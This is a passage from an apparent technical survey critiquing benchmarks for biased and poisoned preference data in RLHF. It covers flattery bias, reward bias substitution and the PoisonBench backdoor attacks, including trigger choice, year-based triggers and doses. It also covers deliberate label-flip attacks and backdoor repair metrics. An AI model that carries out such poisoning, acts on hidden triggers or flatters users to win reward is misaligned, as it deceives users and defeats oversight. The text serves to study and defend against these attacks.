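|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Natural | 82.3% | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| 30% | Flattering | 90.7% | 91.9% | 92.2% |
| 50% | Natural | 86.3% | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| 50% | Flattering | 85.3% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| 70% | Natural | 86.4% | 86.4% | 87.2% |
| 70% | Flattering | 79.7% | 84.0% | 86.2% |

In the 70% setting, the ordinary model lost 6.7 points to flattery and DIR lost only 1.0. DIR's advantage was less consistent with less contamination. When 20% of pairs contained the phrase, DIR lost 2.4 points and the ordinary model lost 2.1.

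The test has a flaw, because high accuracy on the flattering pairs can mean either that a model ignores flattery or that it penalizes it. In the 30% setting, the phrase usually marked the worse response, so the ordinary model learned to penalize it and scored 8.4 points higher on those pairs. DIR gained 4.1 points in the 50% setting, where the phrase carried no information. That gain looks more like the result of penalizing the phrase than of ignoring it.

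A better test uses four versions of each pair, with the phrase in neither response, only the worse one, only the better one, or both. An unbiased model has the same accuracy on all four. A bias toward the phrase lowers accuracy when only the worse response contains it and raises accuracy when only the better one does, while a bias against the phrase has the opposite effects.

Li and colleagues also ran an experiment on formatting with something close to a proper control. To about 71,600 preference pairs, they added pairs of identical text in which the bold or list version was marked as preferred. The bold pairs made up 0.7% of the training data and the list pairs 1.4%, or roughly 500 and 1,000 pairs. The ordinary reward model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time, compared with 49.0% and 52.5% without the added pairs. So few pairs could have such a large effect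 because the text in each pair was identical, so only the formatting could explain the label.

Length bias needs a control even more, because it can appear without any injection. In the dataset Li and colleagues used for their length experiments, the preferred responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones, yet the ordinary reward model's scores correlated with length (0.533) on a separate test set. DIR reduced this correlation to 0.468. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, since longer answers can be better.

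Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, tested the final chat model instead of the reward model. They put an agreeing phrase on the preferred response 80% of the time and on the rejected one 20% of the time. Their method penalises the reward model when its scores are distributed differently for responses with and without the phrase. The "unconditional" version compares all responses together, while the "conditional" version compares preferred and rejected responses separately. After reinforcement learning, they drew 50 responses to each test prompt. Averaged over three runs, all 50 contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional version and 19.78% with the conditional one.

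The last figure doesn't show that the phrase became rare, because a model that used it independently in 97% of its responses would produce it 50 times in a row on only about 20% of prompts. The average share of responses with the phrase would have been easier to interpret. The user in the prompts also suggested the correct answer, so agreeing was accurate. The experiment therefore measures how well a method suppresses a habitual phrase, and gives little evidence about whether the model would agree with a false claim.

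A model's bias score can also fall because the model has become less accurate. In another test by Wang and colleagues, on film reviews, the training data linked positive labels to particular topics. The conditional method brought all three bias scores closer to zero, but average accuracy fell from about 74% to about 59%. Near-random predictions can't show much bias, so a benchmark should report accuracy alongside the bias score.

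### Building counterfactual test pairs

Flattery in real responses is rarely a fixed phrase, and a model might learn to ignore the injected wording while still rewarding flattery in general. Counterfactual pairs test for this with two versions of one response that differ, as far as possible, only in the feature of interest.

A language model can rewrite a response to make it more flattering, but it may also fix typos or change the tone, and the reward model may react to those changes. To address this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, first rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. Both versions therefore include the kinds of incidental changes the rewriting model tends to make.

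They computed two figures for each feature:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the majority of three human judges.

The human judgements matter because the right skew isn't always 50%. People may have good reasons to prefer a list to a paragraph, for example. Model judges preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Reward models had a skew on flattery close to that of people, but their miscalibration was still 40.6%. A benchmark needs to report both skew and miscalibration because a model can prefer flattery as often as people do, but in the wrong comparisons.

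Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected response had been rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. Across five features, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. For flattery it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already favored flattering responses slightly less often than people did, and the extra training widened that gap. With only 100 human-judged pairs per feature, a change of four points could be due to chance.

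Whoever builds the benchmark also has to check that a rewrite hasn't changed which response is better. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a filter for this. A language model adds the bias to the worse response, then a judge sees the two responses in random order and decides which has more substance and whether each contains the bias. The filter keeps a pair only if the better response is still better and only the worse one contains the bias. The pairs were built for training, but the same filter suits a test set if the judge doesn't share the bias.

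Length is the hardest feature to hold constant, since flattery adds words. One solution is to fit the regression

log-odds of preferring the flattering version = β₀ + β₁ × (difference in length)

and report σ(β₀), the preference rate at equal length. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) uses this correction in tests for social stereotypes, along with control sentences that almost always match the originals in word count. The regression works only if the length difference varies between pairs. In a test that swapped pronouns, it was constant and so could not be separated from the effect of the pronoun. The swap also affected grammar, since "they" turned "was" into "were" in 34 of 240 pairs, and at least one reward model's preferences were different on those pairs.

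### How optimisation amplifies a small bias

A bonus of 0.2 for flattery sounds harmless, but developers train the chat model to seek out high scores. In the standard method, the chat model maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed the ideal result of this training, in which

new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × exp(β × reward).

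Here β is the strength of the optimisation. If all flattering responses have one score and all plain ones another, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(β × gap). Suppose a fifth of the starting model's responses are flattering. The learned gaps from the first table then give these rates:

| Flattering responses are | Raters | β = 0 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | All fair | 20% | 20% | 20% |
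| Equally good | 20% biased | 20% | 39% | 61% |
| Worse by 0.5 | All fair | 20% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Worse by 0.5 | 20% biased | 20% | 5.4% | 1.3% |

When the responses are equally good, a pool of raters that chooses flattery 55% of the time produces a model that flatters 61% of the time, three times as often as before training. When flattery makes responses worse, training reduces it despite the bias, but the final model still flatters nearly eight times as often as it would have with fair raters. Comparing that model only with its starting point would make the bias look harmless, so the benchmark also needs a control model trained the same way with fair raters.

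Real rewards vary within each group, so the gap between the group averages may not predict whether flattery becomes more or less common. Shapira and colleagues proved that flattery increases exactly when it has a positive covariance with exp(β × reward) across the starting model's responses, where β is the strength of optimisation. The exponential gives disproportionate weight to the highest scores. For example, suppose every plain response scores 0, while 95% of flattering ones score −0.5 and 5% score 2. Flattering responses score lower on average, and weak optimisation at β = 1 makes them slightly rarer. At β = 2, the few high-scoring ones carry enough weight to make flattery more common. A benchmark should therefore test more than one strength of optimisation.

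They also measured how often public reward models favour agreeing with the user. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. No one had injected a bias into these reward models, which is another reason to include a control.

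They then used best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. As N rose, the chat model agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others. Combining all the questions could hide both changes, so results for the two groups should be reported separately. The theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, but this experiment suggests that its prediction about the direction of change holds in practice.

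Testing only one stage leaves the cause of a result unclear. Li and colleagues tested the reward model for flattery, which doesn't show how much flattery a chat model would learn from it. Wang and colleagues tested the chat model, but it had already learned the phrase during supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, before the reward model was used. Best-of-N lets a tester check both stages with little compute. The tester can save one large set of responses from the starting model, score them with both the biased and the control reward models, and compare the selected responses for several values of N. A full reinforcement-learning run is still worth doing for the most important settings, because it can find responses that the starting model would almost never produce.

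### When suppressing one bias strengthens another

Developers often subtract a length penalty from the reward when their model becomes wordy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested what else this penalty changes. They used reinforcement learning to train a small chat model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with no penalty, a moderate penalty or a strong penalty, using four random seeds for each.

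| Measurement | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty had the intended effect on length, but it also made the model more confident and much less accurate on trivia. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have missed the problem. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the changes.

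Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and explain it as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. Shorter answers also leave less room for caveats and careful reasoning, which could explain some of the damage without any such shift. Either way, measuring length could not detect the harm the penalty caused.

They also checked whether length was related to sycophancy, using 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter on average. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

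Most reward-model benchmarks can't detect substitution because they score a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score of this kind can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or does overall harm, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. They constructed four cases with the same reward model, correction and test set, but different starting chat models. Any score on the fixed test set is the same in all four cases, but the outcomes after optimisation differ.

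Published corrections show similar problems. One method cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Those correlations pooled responses to different prompts, but optimisation compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five corrected models favoured shorter responses, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a correction that increased one reward model's length correlation from 0.369 to 0.441 on a test set unlike the data used to fit the correction.

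A benchmark that tests bias corrections therefore has to do more than measure the injected bias:

- It should optimise against the reward model before and after the correction, through best-of-N or a short training run, from at least two starting models of different families.
- It should measure length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting responses, even if the injected bias concerned only one of them.
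- It should report the overall scale of the rewards. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect as halving β, so a correction can appear to work just because it weakened the optimisation.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works, none of which had measured enough to rule out substitution. Twelve found that the optimised model had improved, but didn't track the other biases well enough to show that none had grown. Even a benchmark that follows all of these steps can only rule out substitution among the features it measures.

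### Biases that vary with the rater's state

So far b has been constant, but a rater may judge differently after hours of reading distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that strained raters come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. They cite evidence that content moderators and people who label harmful material often work under psychological strain, but they have no data from preference raters. It is unknown whether preference raters experience the same strain, and whether it changes their choices.

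Their numbers are also illustrative. If 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the validating response by 15 percentage points, the preference for that response across all labels rises from 50% to 53% on an evenly matched pair. The reward model then learns a bonus of 0.12 for validation, which optimisation can amplify like any other bonus.

Shared working conditions would make such a shift harder to detect. In their example, 1,000 raters each give one label and work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, so they provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The 95% margin on a pooled preference near 50% would then be about 14 points either way instead of 3, and a three-point shift would fall well within that margin.

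Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study with 200 prompts and three training stages of one open-weight model. They would test whether their text measures reliably detect the predicted style, but the study could not show that raters' strain caused it. Establishing the cause would require records of individual raters over time or a controlled experiment.

A benchmark can simulate the effect without waiting for that evidence. The builder can replace b with b × s, where s is the share of the rater's last 50 or so items that were distressing. The dataset would keep the rater's identity and the time of each label. A second dataset with the same average bias spread evenly over time would show whether a method uses the timing. The test comparisons have to come from raters with s = 0.

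## Testing models trained on poisoned preference data

A biased rater shifts many comparisons slightly, whereas an attacker usually corrupts a small share of them completely, often only where the prompt contains a trigger. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters against this kind of corruption. The results vary widely between models, but much of the difference depends on the trigger and the target behaviour, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a model is robust.

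### The two attacks in PoisonBench

The first attack, content injection, makes a model mention a particular name or topic. In 3% of the 160,800 training pairs in the HH-RLHF dataset, the researchers added a trigger to the prompt and had a language model rewrite the preferred response to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration.

The second attack, alignment deterioration, makes a model worse in one respect when the trigger is present. It uses UltraFeedback, where each response has separate ratings for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. In 5% of the pairs (3,098), the researchers added the trigger and marked as preferred the response that was worse in the chosen respect. They picked pairs with similar overall ratings, so the swapped labels are hard to spot.

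Both attacks use the same trigger, a common short question at the end of the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned each model on clean responses, then ran DPO for one pass through the poisoned pairs. They also trained a control for each model on clean pairs with the same settings.

The poison changes the length of the responses as well as their content. Responses with an injected name average about 67 words, compared with 50 for the originals. In the helpfulness attack, the responses marked as preferred average 163 words and the rejected ones 230, so a model could become less helpful after the trigger partly by learning to be brief. For this reason, response length is worth reporting next to the target behaviour.

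### What the stealthiness score leaves out

Fu and colleagues compute two scores for content injection:

- attack success = f(poisoned model, trigger) − f(clean model)
- stealthiness = 1 − |f(poisoned model, no trigger) − f(clean model)|

Here f is the share of responses that mention the target. For alignment deterioration, f is instead the average score that a reward model gives for the chosen quality, and the subtraction in the first formula is reversed because the attacker wants that score to fall. The overall score is average attack success multiplied by average stealthiness.

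In the first test, an attack success of 50 therefore means that mentions of the target rose by 50 percentage points. In the second, it means that a reward-model score fell by 50 points, from around 60 for most models. The two results measure different things, so they shouldn't be averaged.

Both formulas also use the same figure for the clean model, so they don't measure how the trigger affects that model. This hardly matters for mentions of Tesla, but adding a question to a prompt could easily change how helpful any model's answer looks. Testing both models on both kinds of prompt, as in the two-by-two comparison described earlier, would remove that effect.

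The definition of stealthiness almost guarantees a score close to 100% when the target is rare. The clean models mentioned Tesla in only 2 to 10 of 8,552 test responses. A poisoned model that mentioned Tesla in 1% of ordinary responses would do so about 86 times, more than eight times as often as any clean model, but its stealthiness would still be about 99%.

Multiplying the two scores can also make a general change in behaviour look like a backdoor. Phi-2, a small model, had an attack success of 8.75 points for immigration and a stealthiness of 93.05%. These scores imply that it mentioned immigration in about 8.9% of responses with the trigger and 7.1% without it, so less than 2 points depended on the trigger. Llama-2-13B had an average overall score of 11.1, but its rates with and without the trigger differed by only 4.7 points on average. A benchmark should report that difference alongside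 the other scores.

### Differences between models

Average success for content injection ranged from under 1 point to about 82. These are the averages over the four targets for the six families that have more than one size among the 22 models:

| Family | Attack success by model size, in points |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5B: 8.0; 1.5B: 29.2; 3B: 15.7; 7B: 31.0; 14B: 78.3; 32B: 54.0 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4B: 36.8; 14B: 81.9 |
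| Llama-2 | 7B: 66.9; 13B: 12.0 |
| OLMo | 1B: 9.7; 7B: 15.0 |
| Gemma-2 | 2B: 10.6; 9B: 8.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6B: 2.3; 9B: 0.7 |

Larger models were more vulnerable in three families and less vulnerable in the other three, and even in Qwen-2.5 vulnerability rose unevenly with size. The averages also depend heavily on which four targets were tested. Llama-2-7B scored 4.3 for Tesla and 95.9 for Trump, while Qwen-2.5-7B scored 77.7 for Starbucks and 1.7 for Trump, so replacing one target could move either model's average by more than 20 points. The published results also don't show how much scores vary between training runs. The table is therefore a poor basis for ranking models or predicting how vulnerable a larger one would be.

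Resistance to one attack also does not carry over to the other. Even after five passes through the data, content injection raised Yi-1.5-9B's mentions of Tesla and Trump by less than 10 points. But alignment deterioration lowered its helpfulness score by 49 points. Across all 22 models, the trigger lowered helpfulness by 21 to 58 points and honesty by at most 12.

*PoisonForge* found a similar pattern in instruction tuning, where models learn from example responses instead of preferences. With 1% of the data poisoned, 11 of 12 models had an attack success rate (ASR) above 70% in the configuration that worked best against them. The design of the poison mattered more than model size. An average over configurations can hide a model's worst result, so that result belongs in the report too.

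### Changing only the trigger

Fu and colleagues repeated the Tesla attack on two models with eight different triggers. Everything else stayed the same.

| Trigger | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Common short question (the default) | 5.6 | 64.8 |
| Phrase unrelated to the conversation | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| Another unrelated phrase | 84.5 | 95.6 |
| Out-of-place word in capitals | 96.6 | 99.4 |
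| Common verb | 56.8 | 87.7 |
| Polite word | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Emoticon | 5.1 | 48.3 |
| Punctuation | 20.6 | 1.9 |

Llama-3-8B looks fairly safe with the default trigger but almost defenceless with the word in capitals. Which model is more vulnerable also depends on the trigger. Qwen-1.5-14B is far more vulnerable with the default, the two are within 3 points of each other with the word in capitals, and Llama-3-8B is more vulnerable with punctuation. Triggers that don't fit the surrounding text generally worked better, probably because they are easier to tell apart from ordinary prompts.

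The main comparison of 22 models used only the default trigger, which is among the weakest of the eight on Llama-3-8B. An attacker who can choose the trigger will pick one that works, so a benchmark needs at least one conspicuous trigger and one natural one, scored separately.

Rewording the trigger weakened the backdoor but did not always remove it. In the helpfulness test, the original trigger question lowered Llama-3-8B's score by 48.0 points, and six paraphrases lowered it by 2.4 to 19.2 points. Qwen-1.5-14B's score fell by 50.2 points with the original question and by 3.9 to 29.2 points with the paraphrases. The smallest drops might also occur in a clean model given the same extra question. The larger ones are more worrying because ordinary users could easily type such a question by accident.

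Another experiment used triggers with a natural order. The researchers added a line stating the current year to every training prompt. The year was 2022 or 2023 in clean pairs and 2024 or 2025 in poisoned pairs. They then measured helpfulness on prompts with those years and with four others that never appeared in training.

| Year in the prompt | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 (unseen) | 63.0, 63.0 | 62.7, 62.7 |
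| 2022 and 2023 (clean) | 63.0, 63.2 | 62.9, 63.1 |
| 2024 and 2025 (poisoned) | 27.5, 27.2 | 18.8, 17.9 |
| 2026 and 2027 (unseen) | 28.2, 32.1 | 18.7, 18.7 |

Both models behaved on unseen later years much as they did on the poisoned ones, and on unseen earlier years as they did on the clean ones. The results were similar for version numbers, although on Llama-3-8B the effect weakened for versions further from the poisoned ones. Its helpfulness was 50.1 and 53.9 on the two poisoned versions, 55.9 and 56.3 on the next two, and about 63 on the earlier ones.

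Fu and colleagues call this a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and pursues other goals once people are using it. That seems too strong, because the training data showed the models how to behave on each side of a boundary, and the models extended the rule. The experiment gives no evidence that they had goals of their own or were hiding anything.

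The false trigger rate depends on the trigger's intended scope. If an attacker wants the behaviour to start in 2024 and continue, a model that shows it in response to 2027 counts as a success, but if the trigger is meant to be 2024 alone, the same response is a false trigger. The benchmark's builder has to define what the trigger covers before running the test, and should include unseen values on both sides of any boundary.

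### Does success rise log-linearly with the dose?

One of the headline findings of PoisonBench is a "log-linear relationship" between the share of poisoned data and the effect of the attack. The researchers varied the share r from 0.01% to 5% and fitted the equation

log f = a × r + b,

where f is how often the model mentions the target. Five of the six fits have an R² of 0.89 or more, which sounds convincing. But this equation makes f exponential in r, so it has no ceiling, and f is a share of responses that can't exceed 100%. The table compares the fits' predictions with the frequency measured at 3% in the main experiment.

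| Model and target | Measured at 3% | Fit at 3% | Fit at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, Tesla | 1.3% | 1.2% | 8.0% |
| Phi-2, Trump | 1.7% | 1.9% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, Tesla | 5.7% | 4.5% | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B, Trump | 86.5% | 189% | about 7,300% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, Tesla | 64.9% | 6.5% | 140% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, Trump | 83.3% | 71% | about 2,700% |

Three of the six predictions are impossible at 5%, which is within the range the researchers tested, and one is already impossible at 3%. The Qwen-1.5-14B fit for Tesla has an R² of 0.97 but is wrong by a factor of ten at 3%. A high R² did little to rule out such errors here, because a fit to the logarithm can closely match the many small frequencies and still be far off where the attack succeeds.

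The plot of these results also has logarithmic scales on both axes. A straight line on it would mean that doubling the share of poison multiplies the frequency by a fixed factor. That relationship is a power law, which differs from the fitted equation.

Fu and colleagues' fits suggest that low doses of poison have little effect, contrary to their conclusion that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model. For Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla, poisoning 0.1% of the pairs would add less than one mention in 8,552 responses. The fits are evidence that mentions rise with the dose in these three models, and that the rise can be steep somewhere between 0.01% and 5%, but they can't be used to extrapolate or to find a safe dose.

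A better starting point would be a curve with a ceiling, such as

log(f / (1 − f)) = a + b × log(number of poisoned pairs).

Some attacks may level off well below 100%, and the curve then needs a lower ceiling. The builder should leave a few doses out of the fit and check the curve's predictions against them. On a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, doses of 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 5% would be about 160, 480, 1,600, 4,800 and 8,000 poisoned pairs.

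PoisonBench varied the share of poisoned pairs but kept the dataset's size fixed, so its results can't show whether the number of poisoned pairs or their share matters. The near-constant number found for simple backdoors in pretraining may not apply to preference data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites a theoretical result that the number of pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the dataset. That result concerns an attacker who wants to impose a whole policy, which is far more ambitious than adding a brand name after a trigger. The dose-response grid described earlier, with preference pairs in place of documents, would test which rule holds for a given attack.

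### Algorithms for noisy preferences

Several variants of DPO are meant to cope better with unreliable labels or overfitting. Fu and colleagues tested four alternatives on Llama-2-7B, measuring alignment deterioration on HH-RLHF. The scores are averages over attacks on helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Algorithm | Attack success | Stealthiness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 | 93.5% |
| rDPO | 28.6 | 95.1% |
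| SLiC-HF | 28.4 | 95.4% |
| SimPO | 27.6 | 95.7% |
| IPO | 22.7 | 88.4% |

rDPO was designed for mislabelled preferences, yet it lowered attack success by only 1.4 points. The reason is probably its assumption about the errors. It treats every label as having the same chance ε of being flipped, and in effect corrects the observed preference rate by

corrected rate = (observed rate − ε) ÷ (1 − 2ε).

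If the assumed label error rate ε is 10% and raters prefer a response 82% of the time, the corrected rate is 90%, which is right if the errors are random. But an attacker who uses a trigger corrupts nearly every pair that contains it, so the worse response in those pairs is labeled as preferred almost 100% of the time. The formula turns 100% into 112.5%, which pushes the model further towards the poisoned preference.

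DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap between the preferred and rejected responses, whereas IPO targets a fixed gap, so it should be less prone to overfitting a small set of poisoned pairs. IPO had the lowest attack success in the table, but also the lowest stealthiness. On prompts without the trigger, its helpfulness differed from the clean model's by 21.4 points.

The stealthiness formula takes an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether helpfulness on plain prompts rose or fell. IPO's attack success for helpfulness was 29.5 points, and its score on plain prompts changed by 21.4. If that score fell, the poison had made the model worse in general, and only about 8 points of the damage depended on the trigger. If it rose, the gap between plain and triggered prompts was about 51 points. Reporting the signed change would distinguish the two cases. The smaller differences between algorithms are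 also weak evidence, because the test used one model and no repeated runs.

### Random and deliberate flips without a trigger

An attacker who works as an annotator may be unable to edit prompts or responses but can still flip preference labels. A benchmark for this case needs to compare flips chosen at random with the same number of flips chosen to do damage.

In an early comparison, *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Wang, Wu and colleagues flipped safety preferences to try to make a model write longer answers. They trained a reward model on the altered data, then used it to tune a 7-billion-parameter chat model.

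| Measurement | No flips | Random flips | Deliberate flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | n/a | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Reward model prefers the safer response | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

The deliberate flips lengthened answers about twice as much as the random ones. The 57.1% for random flips is weak evidence by itself, because a second clean model would also give the longer answer on roughly half the prompts. The reward model's accuracy on safety hardly changed with either kind of flip, even though random flips nearly doubled the share of harmful answers from the tuned model. However, the reward model scored the longer response higher on 41.5% of test pairs with no flips, 46.1% with random flips and 50.2% with deliberate ones. A tester who checked the reward model only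 for safety would have missed both the longer answers and the harmful ones.

Which labels are flipped can also change which training method looks best. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on preferences between short emotional texts, with 10% to 40% of the labels flipped. Some flips were random, and others were in the pairs with the largest gap in reward, where the correct preference was clearest.

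Their own method, TPO, adds a penalty of ρ × M to the DPO loss whenever the margin M in favour of the labelled response is positive. The DPO loss always falls as the margin grows, but with the penalty it is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ρ)/ρ). For ρ = 0.1, this is about 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence in the label. Training therefore pushes the model less strongly towards certainty about a pair that an attacker has reversed.

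rDPO did best against random flips, the situation it was built for. Against deliberate flips, another robust variant called Dr.DPO did well at low rates, and TPO came out ahead at higher ones. All the methods lost accuracy as the share of flips grew. The researchers chose each method's settings on clean validation data, so a developer without any would probably get worse results. They also tried no value of ε above 0.2 for rDPO, which is too low when 40% of labels are wrong.

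These poisoning results cover only average accuracy. In a separate test without flipped labels, Jian and Yang also reported accuracy for the worst of six groups of texts. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, ordinary DPO and the full version of TPO had nearly the same average accuracy (86.9% and 87.0%), but their worst-group accuracy was 77.8% and 85.1%. An attacker who concentrates flips on one topic could deliberately cause a similar gap between average and worst-group accuracy, so a test of deliberate flips should always report both.

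### How many flips an attack needs

Yang and colleagues worked out why deliberate flips are so much more efficient, for a simplified model in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt. Training adjusts the weights θ by following the gradient of the loss. For a pair with label o (+1 or −1) and DPO margin u, the loss is −log σ(o × u). Its gradient is −o × σ(−o × u) × ∇u. Flipping the label changes this to o × σ(o × u) × ∇u. The two logistic terms add up to 1, so the difference is

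change in gradient = o × ∇u = o × β × Δψ,

where Δψ is the difference between the two responses' features and β is DPO's scaling constant. The change doesn't depend on θ, so each flip gives training the same fixed push from start to finish. An attacker who wants a particular set of weights has to find flips whose pushes add up to the right total.

If no feature vector is longer than 1, flipping one preference label changes the loss gradient by a vector of length at most 2β. An attacker therefore needs at least G/(2β) flips to exactly cancel the clean loss's gradient at the attacker's target, where G is the length of that gradient.

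This bound assumes that every push points in the same direction. In real data they differ, and Yang and colleagues proved that K flips can't succeed if

(G − tolerance)² > B² × (K + μ × K × (K − 1)).

B is the longest push and μ is the greatest similarity between any two pushes, from 0 to 1. With B = 1, μ = 0.1 and K = 100, the attack is impossible if G exceeds the tolerance by more than about 33. If μ were 1, G would have to exceed it by more than 100. An attacker can therefore do more with a dataset that has many near-identical comparisons than with a varied one, and dataset builders can report how similar their comparisons are.

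The experiments are small. In one, flipping 7 of 50 real comparisons left the trained policy about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the attacker's target. The researchers knew this target was reachable because they had built it from a known set of flips. In a full language model, the effect of a flip generally changes during training, so the guarantees no longer apply directly. If the impossibility condition isn't met, an attack still may not exist.

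A published attack may also have used more flips than it needed. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) gives a method that searches for a dataset with fewer flips that would produce the same reward function as a given poisoned dataset. A defence that withstands one attack that flips 5% of the preference pairs may fail against another that flips the same number but chooses them better. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes defences against targeted flips as a gap in the research on fixed preference datasets, and proposes versions of DPO for a known flip budget.

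### Learning a preference without acting on it

DPO teaches a model to favour one response over another, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will write anything like the favoured response. Suppose a model gives the attacker's response a probability of one in a million and the alternative ten in a million. If training raises the first to two in a million and lowers the second to one in five million, the model has learned the poisoned preference but will still almost always write something else.

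An appendix to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* describes DPO runs on two models with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned. The poisoning was meant to make the models express a negative view of AI whenever a prompt was about AI. In each poisoned pair, the preferred response expressed that view and the rejected one gave similar information without it.

| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
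| Poisoned training pairs ranked the attacker's way, before DPO | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| The same, after DPO | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| ASR on new prompts, before DPO | 1% | 1% |
| The same, after DPO | 30% | 7% |

Both models learned nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but the one that learned slightly more had a much lower attack success rate (ASR). The researchers suggest that DPO's focus on relative preference may explain this. The experiment can't confirm it, because the ranking test uses pairs from training, while the ASR measures what the models write in response to new prompts. The models may have memorised the training pairs without learning a general preference, or they may have learned a general preference that doesn't affect what they write.

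Two more measurements would separate these explanations: how often the model ranks new pairs of the same kind the attacker's way, and what it writes when given the prompts from the poisoned training pairs. If it ranks new pairs the attacker's way but rarely writes the responses the attacker favours, the preference has generalised but isn't affecting the output. If it ranks new pairs correctly, memorisation is more likely. The experiment also needs a control trained with DPO on clean pairs, because the "before" figures come from models that hadn't been through DPO. Each configuration was run only once.

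DPO doesn't reliably prevent poisoned preference data from affecting a model's responses. Several models in PoisonBench mentioned the attacker's target more than 90% of the time after DPO. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisoned 8% of the preference pairs for a model that handles images and text, and reached an attack success rate of about 80% on one task. Human evaluation and an automatic judge gave closely matching results.

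Poisoning the examples a model learns to imitate is often more effective than poisoning its preference data. When Fu and colleagues moved content injection from preference training to supervised fine-tuning, average success rose from 3.6 to 86.4 points on Phi-2 and from 42.5 to 95.3 on Llama-3-8B. Phi-2's low score in the main comparison is therefore weak evidence of how it would cope with poisoned data at another stage.

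## Measuring harm that average accuracy and attack success both miss

A model can have a low attack success rate (ASR) and good clean accuracy but still have become worse for some users. The damage may be limited to a few classes or to people who write in a particular dialect. It may also affect how the model reaches its answers, or appear only after further training.

### Losses in single classes

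Backdoor repair changes a trained model to remove a backdoor, usually with a small set of clean data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) tested six common repair methods on image classifiers. One test used CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 equally common classes, and a backdoor whose trigger differs from image to image. In this test, D3, a method that pushes the model's weights away from their backdoored values, cut the attack success rate from 86% to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points. But in each of three repair runs, the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points of accuracy.

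With 100 equally sized classes, a 25-point loss in one class lowers average accuracy by only 0.25 points, which small gains elsewhere can easily outweigh. If each of the other 99 classes gains about one point, overall accuracy rises by about 0.7 points despite the loss.

Song and colleagues define three measures to go alongside overall accuracy:

- Class-wise preservation loss is a class's accuracy before repair minus its accuracy after repair, or zero if the class improved.
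- Worst-class preservation loss is the largest of these losses.
- Tail preservation loss is the average loss over the worst-affected 20% of classes. If 20% isn't a whole number of classes, the last one counts in part. With 43 classes, for example, the ninth-worst gets a weight of 0.6.

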